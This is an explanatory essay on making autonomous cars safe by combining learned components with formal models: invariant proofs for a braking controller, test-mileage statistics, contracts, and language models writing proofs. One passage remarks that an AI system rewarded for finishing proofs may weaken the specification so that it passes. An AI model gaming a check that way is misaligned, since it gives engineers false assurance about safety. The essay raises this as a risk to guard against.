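# Combining learned components with formal models in autonomous systems

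## Learned components, formal models and what a guarantee is

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it without a person directing each step. Driverless cars and drones are the usual examples. Most autonomous systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training gradually changes those values until the outputs fit a set of examples, such as pictures labelled by whether they contain a pedestrian, or, in reinforcement learning, until the network's actions earn a high score. The results can be very good, but the trained network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them how it will respond to a picture unlike the ones it trained on.

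A formal model is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, precise enough for proofs. A formal model of a car may contain only a position, a speed and the laws of motion. Engineers also write a specification, which states precisely what the system must always or never do, and then try to prove that every behaviour the model allows meets it. This works only if somebody can write the model down, which is very hard for a city street. Engineers therefore try to combine formal models with learned components, using the learned components for what nobody can put into equations and keeping the formal models for what must not go wrong.

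### Testing and proof

The usual way to test whether a car is safe is to drive it, on the road or in simulation. A crash shows that something is wrong, but a thousand runs without one don't prove that the car is safe. Speed and distance vary continuously, so the car can be in infinitely many situations, and Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that no finite set of tests covers them all. The same survey describes a car that follows another and brakes when it is already physically unable to avoid a collision. The mistake came earlier, while the car was still accelerating and nothing had visibly gone wrong, so a check for whether the car was touching anything at that moment would have missed it.

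A proof can cover infinitely many cases by treating speed and distance as symbols, so that one argument holds for all their values. However, the resulting guarantee applies to the model and not to the actual system, as *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) states plainly. How much the guarantee is worth on the road depends on how closely the model matches the system.

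### A car that must stop

A car is driving at speed v straight toward an obstacle a distance d away. Every T seconds, a computer chooses whether the car accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and the car keeps doing so until the next decision. When may it accelerate?

Braking from speed v takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with B = 5 m/s², that is 4 seconds and 40 metres. To accelerate safely, the car needs enough room for both the distance it covers while accelerating and the longer stop from its higher speed. If it has 41 metres left and accelerates at A = 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs 40.8 metres to stop but has only 38.99, so even with the brakes fully on from that moment, it hits the obstacle at about 4.3 m/s.

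So the distance left has to pay for the whole interval up to the next decision as well as for the braking that may follow. During the interval the car covers vT at its present speed, plus AT²/2 because it is speeding up. At the end its speed is v + AT, and stopping from there takes (v + AT)²/(2B). Accelerating is safe only if

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

With v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the three terms are 2, 0.01 and 40.8 metres, for a total of 42.8 metres. Increasing the decision interval T to one second would raise the distance the same car needs to 69.4 metres.

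In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) use this formula as the minimal safe distance for a car that drives itself within a lane. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules in mathematical form, includes a following distance that *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives in full. That distance has one more term than this formula, which subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle in front and is zero when that vehicle is standing still.

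### Proof by invariant

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. It therefore always holds, by the same reasoning as mathematical induction. For the braking car, the invariant is that the stopping distance, v²/(2B), is at most the distance left, d.

We require it to hold at the start, because no controller can prevent a crash if the car begins at 20 m/s and 30 metres from a wall.

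Next, braking preserves the condition that the stopping distance is no larger than the distance left, because each metre the car covers while braking reduces both by a metre. Accelerating preserves it too, since the formula above permits acceleration only when the distance left at the end of the interval will be enough to stop from the new, higher speed. Partway through the interval the car has covered less ground and gained less speed, so the condition also holds then.

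Finally, the invariant has to imply the specification. A stopping distance is never negative, so d never falls below zero, and the car never passes the obstacle.

For example, if the car is 43 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it may accelerate, because that requires 42.8 metres. A tenth of a second later it has 40.99 metres left and needs 40.80 to stop. Accelerating again would require 43.6 metres, so it has to brake, and it stops 19 centimetres from the obstacle.

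The specification itself, d ≥ 0, cannot serve as the invariant because the steps do not preserve it. A car one metre from the obstacle and approaching at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0, but a tenth of a second later it does not, whatever the controller picks. The invariant has to be stronger than the specification, and finding one that is strong enough is much of the work. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian found theirs by hand.

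The paper also gives a good example of what proofs catch. The formula cautiously assumes full acceleration until the next decision, so the paper tries a more permissive version that uses the acceleration a the car is actually requesting: vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B). This version fails when the car brakes gently and stops before the interval is over. Suppose a car at 2 m/s requests gentle braking at 3 m/s², with one second between decisions. The formula gives a stopping distance of 0.6 metres, but the car needs 0.67, because the formula continues past the standstill as if the car then rolled backwards. If the obstacle is 0.62 metres away, the rule approves the request and the car hits the obstacle. The solution is to treat that case separately. The paper adds that the faulty formula passes the proof if the model admits only stretches of motion that last exactly T, which I find more instructive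 than the error itself.

### The model as a program

The whole example fits into one formula:

```
v² ≤ 2Bd  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  A ≥ 0  ∧  B > 0   →
[ (  ( a := −B  ∪  ( ?(d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)) ; a := A ) ) ;
     t := 0 ;
     { d′ = −v,  v′ = a,  t′ = 1   &   v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
  )* ]   d ≥ 0
```

The first line gives the starting conditions, with the invariant rearranged as v² ≤ 2Bd. The second gives the control choice, in which the car either brakes or, if the test after the question mark succeeds, accelerates (∪ means "or"). Then a clock t starts from zero and the car moves. The primes stand for rates of change, so the distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a while the car is not going backwards and the clock has not passed T. The star means that all this repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", which includes the moments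 between decisions because the motion may stop at any moment up to T.

The notation comes from differential dynamic logic, which Platzer developed for hybrid systems, which mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. A person supplies the invariant, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the three obligations: that the invariant holds at the start, that one round preserves it, and that it implies the specification. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives almost the same program for a car approaching a stop sign. In the letters used here, its test for acceleration is 2Bd ≥ v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT), which is the distance formula multiplied by 2B. Because A, B and T remain symbols, a single proof covers both a lorry with poor brakes and a sports car.

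Temporal logic is the other common language for specifications. It describes how a run unfolds over time and leaves the physics to a separate model. Amir Pnueli introduced it for this purpose in 1977. In its linear form, □ means "always", so the specification of the braking car is

□ (d ≥ 0).

The letter U means "until". The formula

(a = −B) U (v = 0)

holds if the car brakes until it stands still, and it also requires that the car does at some point stand still. Formulas of the second kind are useful for the order of events, such as waiting at a junction until the way is clear. An "always" formula is easy to satisfy on its own, since a parked car never hits anything, so engineers usually add a requirement that the car gets somewhere.

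### What the guarantee depends on

Cars consist of many parts made by many teams, and contracts are a way to prove things about those parts separately. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component must deliver if the assumption holds. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which a component fulfils its contract if the guarantee holds in every environment that meets the assumption. The contract requires nothing of the component in other environments.

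Selvaraj and colleagues divide control of their car among three components. The first, which may be a neural network, requests an acceleration and must keep its requests within stated limits. The second reports a position the car must not pass and must leave enough room for braking. If both meet these requirements, the third, a small safety controller, guarantees a safe acceleration by either passing the request on or replacing it with full braking. The proof doesn't depend on how the network works, because the distance formula already allows for the worst request within those limits. Shields, which restrict a learner to safe actions, are based on the same idea.

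The remaining assumptions concern the world outside the controller. The first is that measurements are correct. In the model, d is the true distance, but a real car has only an estimate, often from a learned component that can be wrong.

The second is that the brakes can decelerate the car at B. On a wet road they might achieve only 4 m/s² instead of 5, which increases the stopping distance from 20 m/s from 40 metres to 50. A car that starts braking at 40 metres, as the proof permits, then hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Choosing a smaller B in advance restores the guarantee, but the car then keeps a longer distance than necessary whenever the brakes perform better than that.

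The third is that the obstacle stands still, which is easy to get wrong. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which the obstacle may take a new position in every round, provided the car still has room to brake. This condition seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that suddenly appears within the car's braking distance. The paper then adds a faulty controller, which checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle before the next decision. In the paper's example, the car starts from rest one metre away and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second, which leaves it 10 centimetres from the obstacle and needing more than half a metre to stop. If the obstacle stayed still, the car would hit it. But the condition rules out an obstacle that close, so the model has to move it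 further away in the next round, and KeYmaera X proves the controller safe.

The fault lies in the proof's invariant, not in the prover. The invariant required only that the car had not passed the obstacle, which is too weak. The paper's remedy is to require an invariant that allows the obstacle to stay where it is. The stopping-distance condition meets this requirement, and with it the proof of the faulty controller fails, as it should. Assumptions can also be so strict that they exclude every situation in which the controller has anything to do. *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) presents a technique that uses the proof to detect such excess constraints.

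Even with sound assumptions, somebody has to check that the software on the car behaves like the model. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, does this for the controller that steers a car along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii proved properties of a simplified model in KeYmaera X, then recorded the real software driving in two simulators and checked the recordings against the model's constraints. The software reached its target points to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The braking car in the worked example stopped 0.19 metres short of the obstacle, so a position error as large as the controller's would be enough to cause a collision unless the model allowed for it.

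## Deciding whether learning or modelling alone is enough

Learned components and formal models both have weaknesses, and Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that neither can be improved enough to do the whole job alone. Sifakis is one of the inventors of model checking, which searches a model's states for violations of a specification, and Harel invented statecharts, a notation for how systems react to events. They recommend hybrid designs, with learned components for some functions and model-based components for others.

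Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates that safety-critical systems need, which are about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours.

### Learning the whole task

In an end-to-end system, one trained model maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands. The usual alternative is a chain of separate modules, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with it. Engineers train the perception module to detect objects, but the detection score may give a parked car behind the vehicle as much weight as a child in front of it. The planner then works from a delayed or simplified summary that leaves out much of what the cameras recorded. Training the whole system together for the final driving result avoids these problems.

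Sifakis and Harel object that nobody can explain what a system that relies on learning alone does, and that no rigorous technique exists for validating it. They mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because people know that traffic lights don't hang in the sky.

Part of this objection is out of date. The 2023 paper calls combining sensor data with general knowledge probably the hardest problem of all, and cites machines' poor progress in understanding language. Language models have since made that example obsolete. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using models trained on both pictures and text to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The meaning of "end-to-end" has also changed. Guan and colleagues point out that many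 current systems keep intermediate results, such as a list of objects or a map of occupied space, and train them together with the planner. Engineers can inspect these results, but inspecting one list of objects doesn't show that the next will be right.

The complaint about validation has held up better. Engineers often test a system in the hardest conditions and assume that it will also cope with easier ones. This assumption is sound for the braking car, because a car that can stop within 43 metres can also stop within 60. But Sifakis reports experiments in which AI agents handled a difficult traffic situation and then failed in a simpler one, with fewer obstacles around the car. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that a system will handle similar situations, and engineers have to resort to counting failures over a very large amount of driving.

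### How much driving a claim needs

Suppose that failures happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then

e^(−λt).

If a given rate would make a clean record less than 5% likely, the clean record rules that rate out with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the test has to last

t ≈ 3/λ.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Ten thousand cars, each driving twelve hours a day, would need almost seven years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours.

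Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At an assumed average of 20 mph, this is about 10⁷ hours, a thirtieth of what the target requires. Even with no failures, those hours would support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

The calculation also understates how much testing is needed, since it assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout. Companies update their cars' software over the air, and strictly speaking, testing has to start again after each update. A new city or a first winter with snow raises the same problem.

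Sifakis and Harel argue that simulated miles cannot be counted as equal to real ones, because some test a great deal and others almost nothing. Somebody first has to show how simulated miles relate to real miles and which situations they cover. In their view, Waymo's tens of billions of simulated miles are therefore not enough on their own to meet the target, even though it requires only six billion miles at 20 mph.

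Two hundred million miles can support less demanding claims, especially about fairly common events. If human drivers have a certain kind of injury crash once per million miles, they would have about 200 over this distance. If the driverless cars had 100, the 95% upper limit on their expected number would be 118, or 59% of the human number. This comparison requires both groups to drive on similar roads and have their crashes counted in the same way.

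Deaths are much rarer. The American rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause two or three over the same distance. If a driverless fleet caused none, the upper limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate. The fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower, and more if even one occurred.

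### Whether measured safety and scale are enough

People who put measured safety first have good arguments against requiring proof. A record of real driving includes the effects of wet brakes and misjudged distances, which a proof covers only through its assumptions. The target of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour is also far stricter than any standard we set for people. At 20 mph, the American death rate corresponds to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 24 times the target. Keeping a car off the road because it misses the target leads to more deaths if the car is safer than human drivers.

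Sifakis calls the argument that AI systems are "good enough" a dangerous lure, and would not deploy them where trust is essential unless they are shown to deserve it. The two sides disagree partly about which safety standard to apply, and more data cannot settle that. If the standard is the human driver, measured safety is a serious alternative to proof, and Waymo says its data already show that its cars make roads safer. But the cars have not driven enough miles to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

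A driving record is also available only after the driving is done. It gives little warning of an event that happens once in ten million hours, because a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have encountered such an event only about once.

The rarity of such events is also a reason to doubt that more data and larger models will be enough. Waymo has replaced many specialised networks with fewer, larger ones, and credits scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as data and computing power grow. Sifakis dismisses the broader idea that reasoning will emerge from scale as a technically unfounded gamble. This seems too harsh, because much of the recent progress in perception and language came from scaling. But average performance improves mostly through common cases, while a bound of 10⁻⁸ concerns very rare ones, and nobody has shown that rare failures decrease at the same pace. Waymo itself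 doesn't rely on scale alone. Sifakis and Harel listed it among the developers of end-to-end systems, but the company rejects purely end-to-end designs and has a separate layer check every planned path.

### Modelling the whole task

Model-based engineering has worked well for aircraft and trains. Its standard procedure, the V-model, starts with the requirements for the whole system and breaks them down into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. Engineers then build and check each part, and check the system again at each level of assembly.

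According to Sifakis and Harel, modelling alone is enough only if engineers know the requirements at the start and can divide them among the components. Autonomous systems don't meet these conditions. They add that even ordinary complex systems often fail the first, because companies build them by modifying older systems.

The braking car's specification, d ≥ 0, can be divided into a rule for the controller, a minimum deceleration for the brakes and a maximum error for the distance measurement. This division fails if a camera and a neural network supply the distance, because the network has to find every obstacle and nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same problem for a network that distinguishes people from other objects. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead,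 such as the minimum distance it keeps from any object. Engineers then have a precise property to prove, but the proof still needs an assumption about the network's output.

Sifakis and Harel also give a mathematical reason, which is undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. With a fixed number of agents that each have finitely many states, a computer can in principle check every combination. If each car has ten states, three cars have 1,000 combinations and twenty have 10²⁰, which is too many to check in practice but still finite. Whether a rule is safe for any number of cars can be undecidable. A row of n simple agents that pass messages can act as the memory of a computer with n cells, so a question about all n can encode whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program.

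The paper concludes that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible. This conclusion is too strong. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all systems, but a particular system may still have a proof. Suppose every car in a column starts with enough room to stop, however hard the car ahead brakes, and always keeps that much room. A proof for one pair of neighbours then covers every pair, so no car hits the one in front of it, however many cars the column has.

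Reaching a destination doesn't split into pairs in this way. Sifakis and Harel describe four cars that meet at a four-way stop and wait for each other for ever, all strictly following the right-of-way rule. Sifakis mentions a real fleet of driverless cars that blocked an intersection for hours in a jam that no single car could resolve. So the claim holds for some global properties and fails for others, including the most important kind of collision avoidance.

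### Proof, synthesis and modelling

The common complaint that formal methods don't scale mixes up three difficulties, and AI has affected them very differently.

One difficulty is the effort needed to prove that a model meets its specification. For the braking car, the proof took an invariant and a page of algebra, but for real software such proofs have taken experts years.

Another is the amount of computation needed for synthesis, in which a program derives a controller from the model and the specification. The simplest methods go through a table of states. If the program divides distance and speed into 100 values each, the braking car has 10,000 states. Each additional car with its own position and speed multiplies this by 10,000, so five additional cars bring the total to 10²⁴. If the specification is written in temporal logic, the computing time also grows doubly exponentially with the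 length of the formula in the worst case.

The third is the difficulty of modelling an open world, which is a problem of knowledge more than of computation. Seshia and colleagues consider a car in a city at rush hour and doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter. In formal verification, engineers usually handle such gaps by letting the modelled environment do anything they cannot rule out. On a street, this would include pedestrians leaping in front of the car from behind every parked van, and the verifier would report too many unrealistic accidents to be useful. Sifakis and Harel cite an analysis of driverless cars that lists 176 hazards, but such a list includes only the hazards its compilers thought of.

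### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small, trusted program checks each proof, rejects invalid ones and makes the model try again. Kleppmann expected this to change the economics of verification, which it did within a year.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and check whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically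 turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and wrote fixes for them.

No team of people would write 180 million lines of proof. Smaller projects also suggest that AI makes it practical to verify more than people could alone. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist in formal methods, using consumer AI subscriptions, took five weeks to build a system from the application down to the chip design, with machine-checked verification at each layer. The paper doesn't claim that others could do the same.

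*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies the same approach to the kind of model that describes a car. It uses language models to write proofs for KeYmaera X, the prover that checked the braking car. It also covers games, in which a car must reach its destination safely while other drivers behave as badly as the rules allow. The method worked on five case studies without being adjusted for any of them.

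Synthesis benefits because checking a controller is often much easier than finding one. *BarrierBench* (2025) contains 100 systems for which a language model has to find a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state whose value separates the states the system can reach from the dangerous ones. For the braking car, v²/(2B) − d would work, since it never rises above zero. In 68 of the systems, the model also has to design the controller. One program looks up similar solved problems, another proposes a certificate, and a third tests it, first on sample data and then with a solver that covers all cases. If a proposal fails, the model just tries again, so there is no need to fill in a table of 10²⁴ states. The worst-case limits of synthesis still apply, but engineers rarely need to solve the worst case.

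### Whether cheaper proofs help with the street

The 123 libraries were a favourable case, because other people had already done most of the modelling. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, whereas no such manual exists for a street. The input is a string of bytes, and every library has much the same specification, that the program must not crash. Even so, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees cover only particular entry points and a modelled version of the processor and operating system.

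Language models cannot yet write the missing model reliably. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests them on writing formal models of eleven real software systems. It runs each system, records what it does and checks whether the formal model predicts the same steps. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that leading language models produced almost flawless syntax on this benchmark, but their formal models matched the real systems only about 46% of the time and satisfied 41% of the conditions that experts had written. The language models tended to describe the textbook version of a protocol instead of the program they were given.

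Newer language models may well score higher, but this task was comparatively easy. The models could read the source code of the system they were describing, and the benchmark could run that system any number of times. Engineers who model a street can compare their model only with recorded drives, which lack most of the dangerous events.

Some errors in specifications are harder to notice because the specification passes a proof checker but doesn't mean what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a language model had to formalise a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The condition is therefore never true, so any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. They also cite a system whose formal versions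 of graduate-level mathematics passed the proof checker's basic tests 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

This is the same mistake as with the faulty braking controller, which KeYmaera X proved safe because the model forced the obstacle to move out of the way. People made this mistake without AI, but an AI system rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to make it more often, since weakening a statement is usually easier than proving it. As Tolmach and Klaus put it, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling.

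Proofs that take little human effort help with one of the conditions that Sifakis and Harel set out, that engineers know all the requirements at the start. This condition was so strict largely because a late change meant repeating a lot of work. If a machine can redo the proof overnight, engineers can begin with the braking car, then add a moving vehicle ahead, a slope, and brakes that weaken as they heat up, and revise the specification whenever testing turns up something new. They can also use models with far more cases than a person would want to work through. So in late 2026 this condition matters much less, at least for the parts of a car that engineers can describe, but the other parts remain almost as hard to describe as before.

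### Combining proof with measurement

Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification", in which engineers assume that the learned parts of a system are correct and prove that the conventional parts are correct. They add that the correctness of a learned part would presumably be probabilistic. For the braking car, the proof would cover the controller, and tests would measure how often the network misjudges the distance by more than the model allows.

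This alone doesn't make the target easier to reach. If every serious misjudgement can cause a crash, the network must make no more than one per 10⁸ hours, and showing this still takes 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving.

The numbers improve if a second component can catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose that the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and that an independent check misses one such error in 10,000. Together they fail at a rate of

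10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Engineers can confirm the first figure with 30,000 hours of error-free driving, and the second by deliberately provoking 30,000 errors and verifying that the check catches them all. A small fleet could do the driving in weeks.

The multiplication is valid only if the two components fail independently. Fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, and two networks trained on the same data may fail on the same inputs. If just 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the check fail, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times the target.

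## Dividing the system into learned and modelled parts

Engineers designing a hybrid system have to decide which parts to learn and which to model. Sifakis and Harel break this decision up by dividing an autonomous agent, such as the program that replaces a car's driver, into five functions. Perception turns sensor data into objects such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. Reflection combines the objects into a semantic model of the surroundings, made up of objects, relations and rules. Goal management chooses which goals to pursue at the moment, and planning works out the commands that achieve them. Knowledge management maintains stored facts, such as how fast a certain type of car can accelerate.

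A car goes through this cycle about ten times a second. A thermostat needs none of the five functions, since it receives a number and follows a fixed rule. The braking car needs only planning, because its model supplies the exact distance and its one goal never changes.

### What to learn and what to model

Perception is the clearest case for learning. Camera images are noisy, ambiguous and very large, and neural networks interpret them better than any hand-written rules. A model can still catch some of the mistakes. In Sifakis's 2026 version of the architecture, perception also checks its results against known physical constraints. If a network places a pedestrian 30 metres from where it placed the same pedestrian a tenth of a second earlier, at least one of the positions is wrong.

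For reflection, the choice between a learned and a modelled part depends on what the car has to predict. Physics limits where another vehicle can be in one second, and a stored map gives the shape of a roundabout before the cameras can see it. But no equation gives the chance that a driver will let someone merge, so engineers learn such predictions from recorded traffic. Better sensors cannot remove all the uncertainty, as Sifakis and Harel point out, because a pedestrian in full view at the kerb may or may not step out. A sensible division is to use a physical model to work out everything the pedestrian could do and a learned predictor to estimate how likely each possibility is. Ideally the safety rules would use only the physical model, but the car would then hardly move, because it would have to allow for any pedestrian stepping off the kerb at any time.

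Goal management has to find goals that are compatible at the moment, such as avoiding collisions, obeying the law and arriving on time. An explicit ranking suits this well because people can read and debate it, and a prover can check that comfort never overrides safety. However, a ranking that works everywhere is much harder to write. In *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, Harel and Marron (2021) doubt that anyone can prescribe in advance what a system should do in every conflict between its goals. Examples from human drivers can settle many of these conflicts, such as whether to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down van, provided that fixed priorities still protect the safety goals.

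Formal models are most useful in planning, because once the car has a semantic model and a goal, it can calculate the commands. A learned planner may be better at merging into dense traffic, where success depends on how other drivers respond. In that case engineers can train the planner and use a formal model to check its plans, as Selvaraj and colleagues did with their safety controller.

In knowledge management, traffic rules and vehicle data belong in an explicit store, where people can find and correct them. New concepts have to come from data, because a car designed before electric scooters became common would have no stored information about them. However, a learned value can make a proof useless even though the proof remains valid. Suppose that after a week on dry roads the car raises its estimate of its braking from 5 to 6 m/s². The proof still holds if the brakes achieve 6, but the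 car now brakes too late on any road where they achieve only 5. A system can safely widen its safety margins by itself, but a person should approve any change that narrows them.

### Which goals allow proof

Sifakis and Harel also sort goals by time horizon. Short-term goals, such as keeping clear of an obstacle or following a path, are usually easy to write as formulas, and control theory already has methods for achieving them. The braking proof deals with a goal of this kind.

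Long-term goals, such as reaching the destination or saving fuel, have no strict deadlines, and a bad route wastes time but doesn't endanger lives. Proof is possible but adds little. Standard route-finding algorithms are proven to find the shortest route on the map, but that route may not be the shortest in reality if the map is wrong.

The medium-term goals are the most difficult, because manoeuvres such as overtaking or crossing a junction have to be safe while other people behave unpredictably. For example, a car at 20 m/s that has to gain 50 metres to overtake a lorry at 15 m/s needs 10 seconds and travels 200 metres in that time. An oncoming vehicle at 20 m/s covers another 200 metres, so the car needs 400 metres of clear road. If the oncoming vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, the car needs 500. With 450 metres of clear road, the safety of the manoeuvre therefore depends on the oncoming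 vehicle's speed. Engineers can prove an overtaking rule correct only if they make assumptions about that speed and assume that nobody pulls out of a side road.

This sorting leads to a hierarchy of controllers, one for each time scale, and engineers can verify each controller separately. But separate proofs don't show that the controllers work together. When the car is halfway through overtaking, the braking controller may treat the oncoming vehicle as an obstacle and stop the car in the wrong lane, which is correct behaviour for a controller whose model contains only stationary obstacles. Sifakis and Harel say that somebody still has to show that the combination behaves as intended. The American standards institute NIST proposed a hierarchical architecture of this kind, called 4D/RCS, but in 2023 Sifakis and Harel were not aware of any full application beyond modest demonstrations.

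### Proving one part and assuming the other

Relative verification, which takes the correctness of the learned parts as given, establishes what Sifakis and Harel call "relative correctness". For the braking car, let d̂ be the distance that a network reports. The assumption is that the network never overestimates the true distance d by more than e metres:

d̂ ≤ d + e.

The controller subtracts e from every reading before it applies the distance formula. If the car starts with enough room to stop, the same proof shows that it never passes the obstacle. With e = 2, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate only if the reading is at least 44.8 metres, instead of the 42.8 it would need with a perfect sensor.

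The proof doesn't show that the network satisfies the assumption or that the reading is recent. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to process a picture, the car moves 4 metres in that time, which alone is twice the two-metre allowance.

As it stands, the theorem gives no guarantee at all once an overestimate exceeds e, even by a centimetre. Engineers can often prove something more useful. If the overestimate is never more than e + x metres, the same argument shows that v²/(2B) ≤ d + x at all times. At the obstacle d is zero, so the speed of the impact is at most

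√(2Bx).

For B = 5 m/s² and one metre of excess error, the collision speed is 3.2 m/s. A small violation of the assumption therefore leads to a slow collision, and engineers can take this into account when deciding how much testing the network needs.

All this requires a definition of "correct" for the network, and the one above is not enough. A network that always reports a distance of zero satisfies it, but the car would never move. Engineers also have to limit underestimates because they can make a car brake hard unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

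Even a probabilistic definition can be misleading if it counts errors per picture. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds, or 40 pictures at ten per second. If a network misses the obstacle in 2% of all pictures and the misses are spread evenly, it misses about once per stop. Each miss makes the car accelerate for a tenth of a second, which uses up 2.8 metres of its margin, so a slightly larger margin solves the problem. Another network with the same 2% error rate may detect 49 obstacles in every picture but never detect the fiftieth, so the car hits one obstacle in fifty, and no realistic margin prevents this.

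The figure also depends on where the pictures come from, so a rate measured on sunny suburban roads does not apply to snow. Engineers also have to decide what the network should detect, because a car should stop for a concrete block but not for an empty plastic bag, and some things on the road are hard even for people to classify. For the braking car, correctness would be better defined by the effect on stopping than by agreement with labelled pictures. This is possible only because the car has one simple task, and a network that serves many tasks needs a separate definition for each.

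### Two proposals for the whole system

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data and used for many tasks. In the Stack, a foundation model may interpret a scene, draft a specification or suggest a test, but it doesn't control the car directly. Its interpretation of the scene goes into a semantic model, which is the starting point for explicit reasoning and planning.

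Most of the work goes into the interface between the network and the semantic model. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the network should supply the evidence, its uncertainty, the place and time to which the result applies, and the conditions under which the result is reliable. If the uncertainty is too large or one of these conditions fails, the output should be "unknown". Engineers write these requirements down as a contract, which they then use to design tests, prove properties of the other parts, and build a runtime monitor that can hand control to a simpler controller. For example, NeuroSymLand, a system for landing drones, turns a network's output into statements with probabilities and reasons about safety before that output influences the landing.

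Contracts would also help with software updates. If a new network meets the old contract, engineers need not repeat the proofs for the rest of the car. They must still test the network against the contract, which is the most laborious part when the failures are very rare. The Stack is still a research agenda, although many of its elements exist separately.

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024. Their approach starts from the proof and requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a certificate that others can check. In the braking example, the world model consists of the equations of motion, the specification is d ≥ 0 and the verifier is KeYmaera X. A realistic specification would contain probabilities. Ammann's *Safeguarded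 AI* (May 2026) gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

The proposals differ most in how much they depend on the world model. Guaranteed safe AI aims for a single quantitative guarantee, which cannot be relied on if the world model leaves out something important. Zheng and colleagues accept that some of their evidence will come from tests and cannot count as a formal guarantee. A gap in their semantic model matters less because tests or the monitor may still reveal it, but their approach cannot give a single number for the risk of the whole system. It is currently the more practical approach for cars on public roads, while guaranteed safe AI suits systems whose surroundings engineers can describe almost completely.

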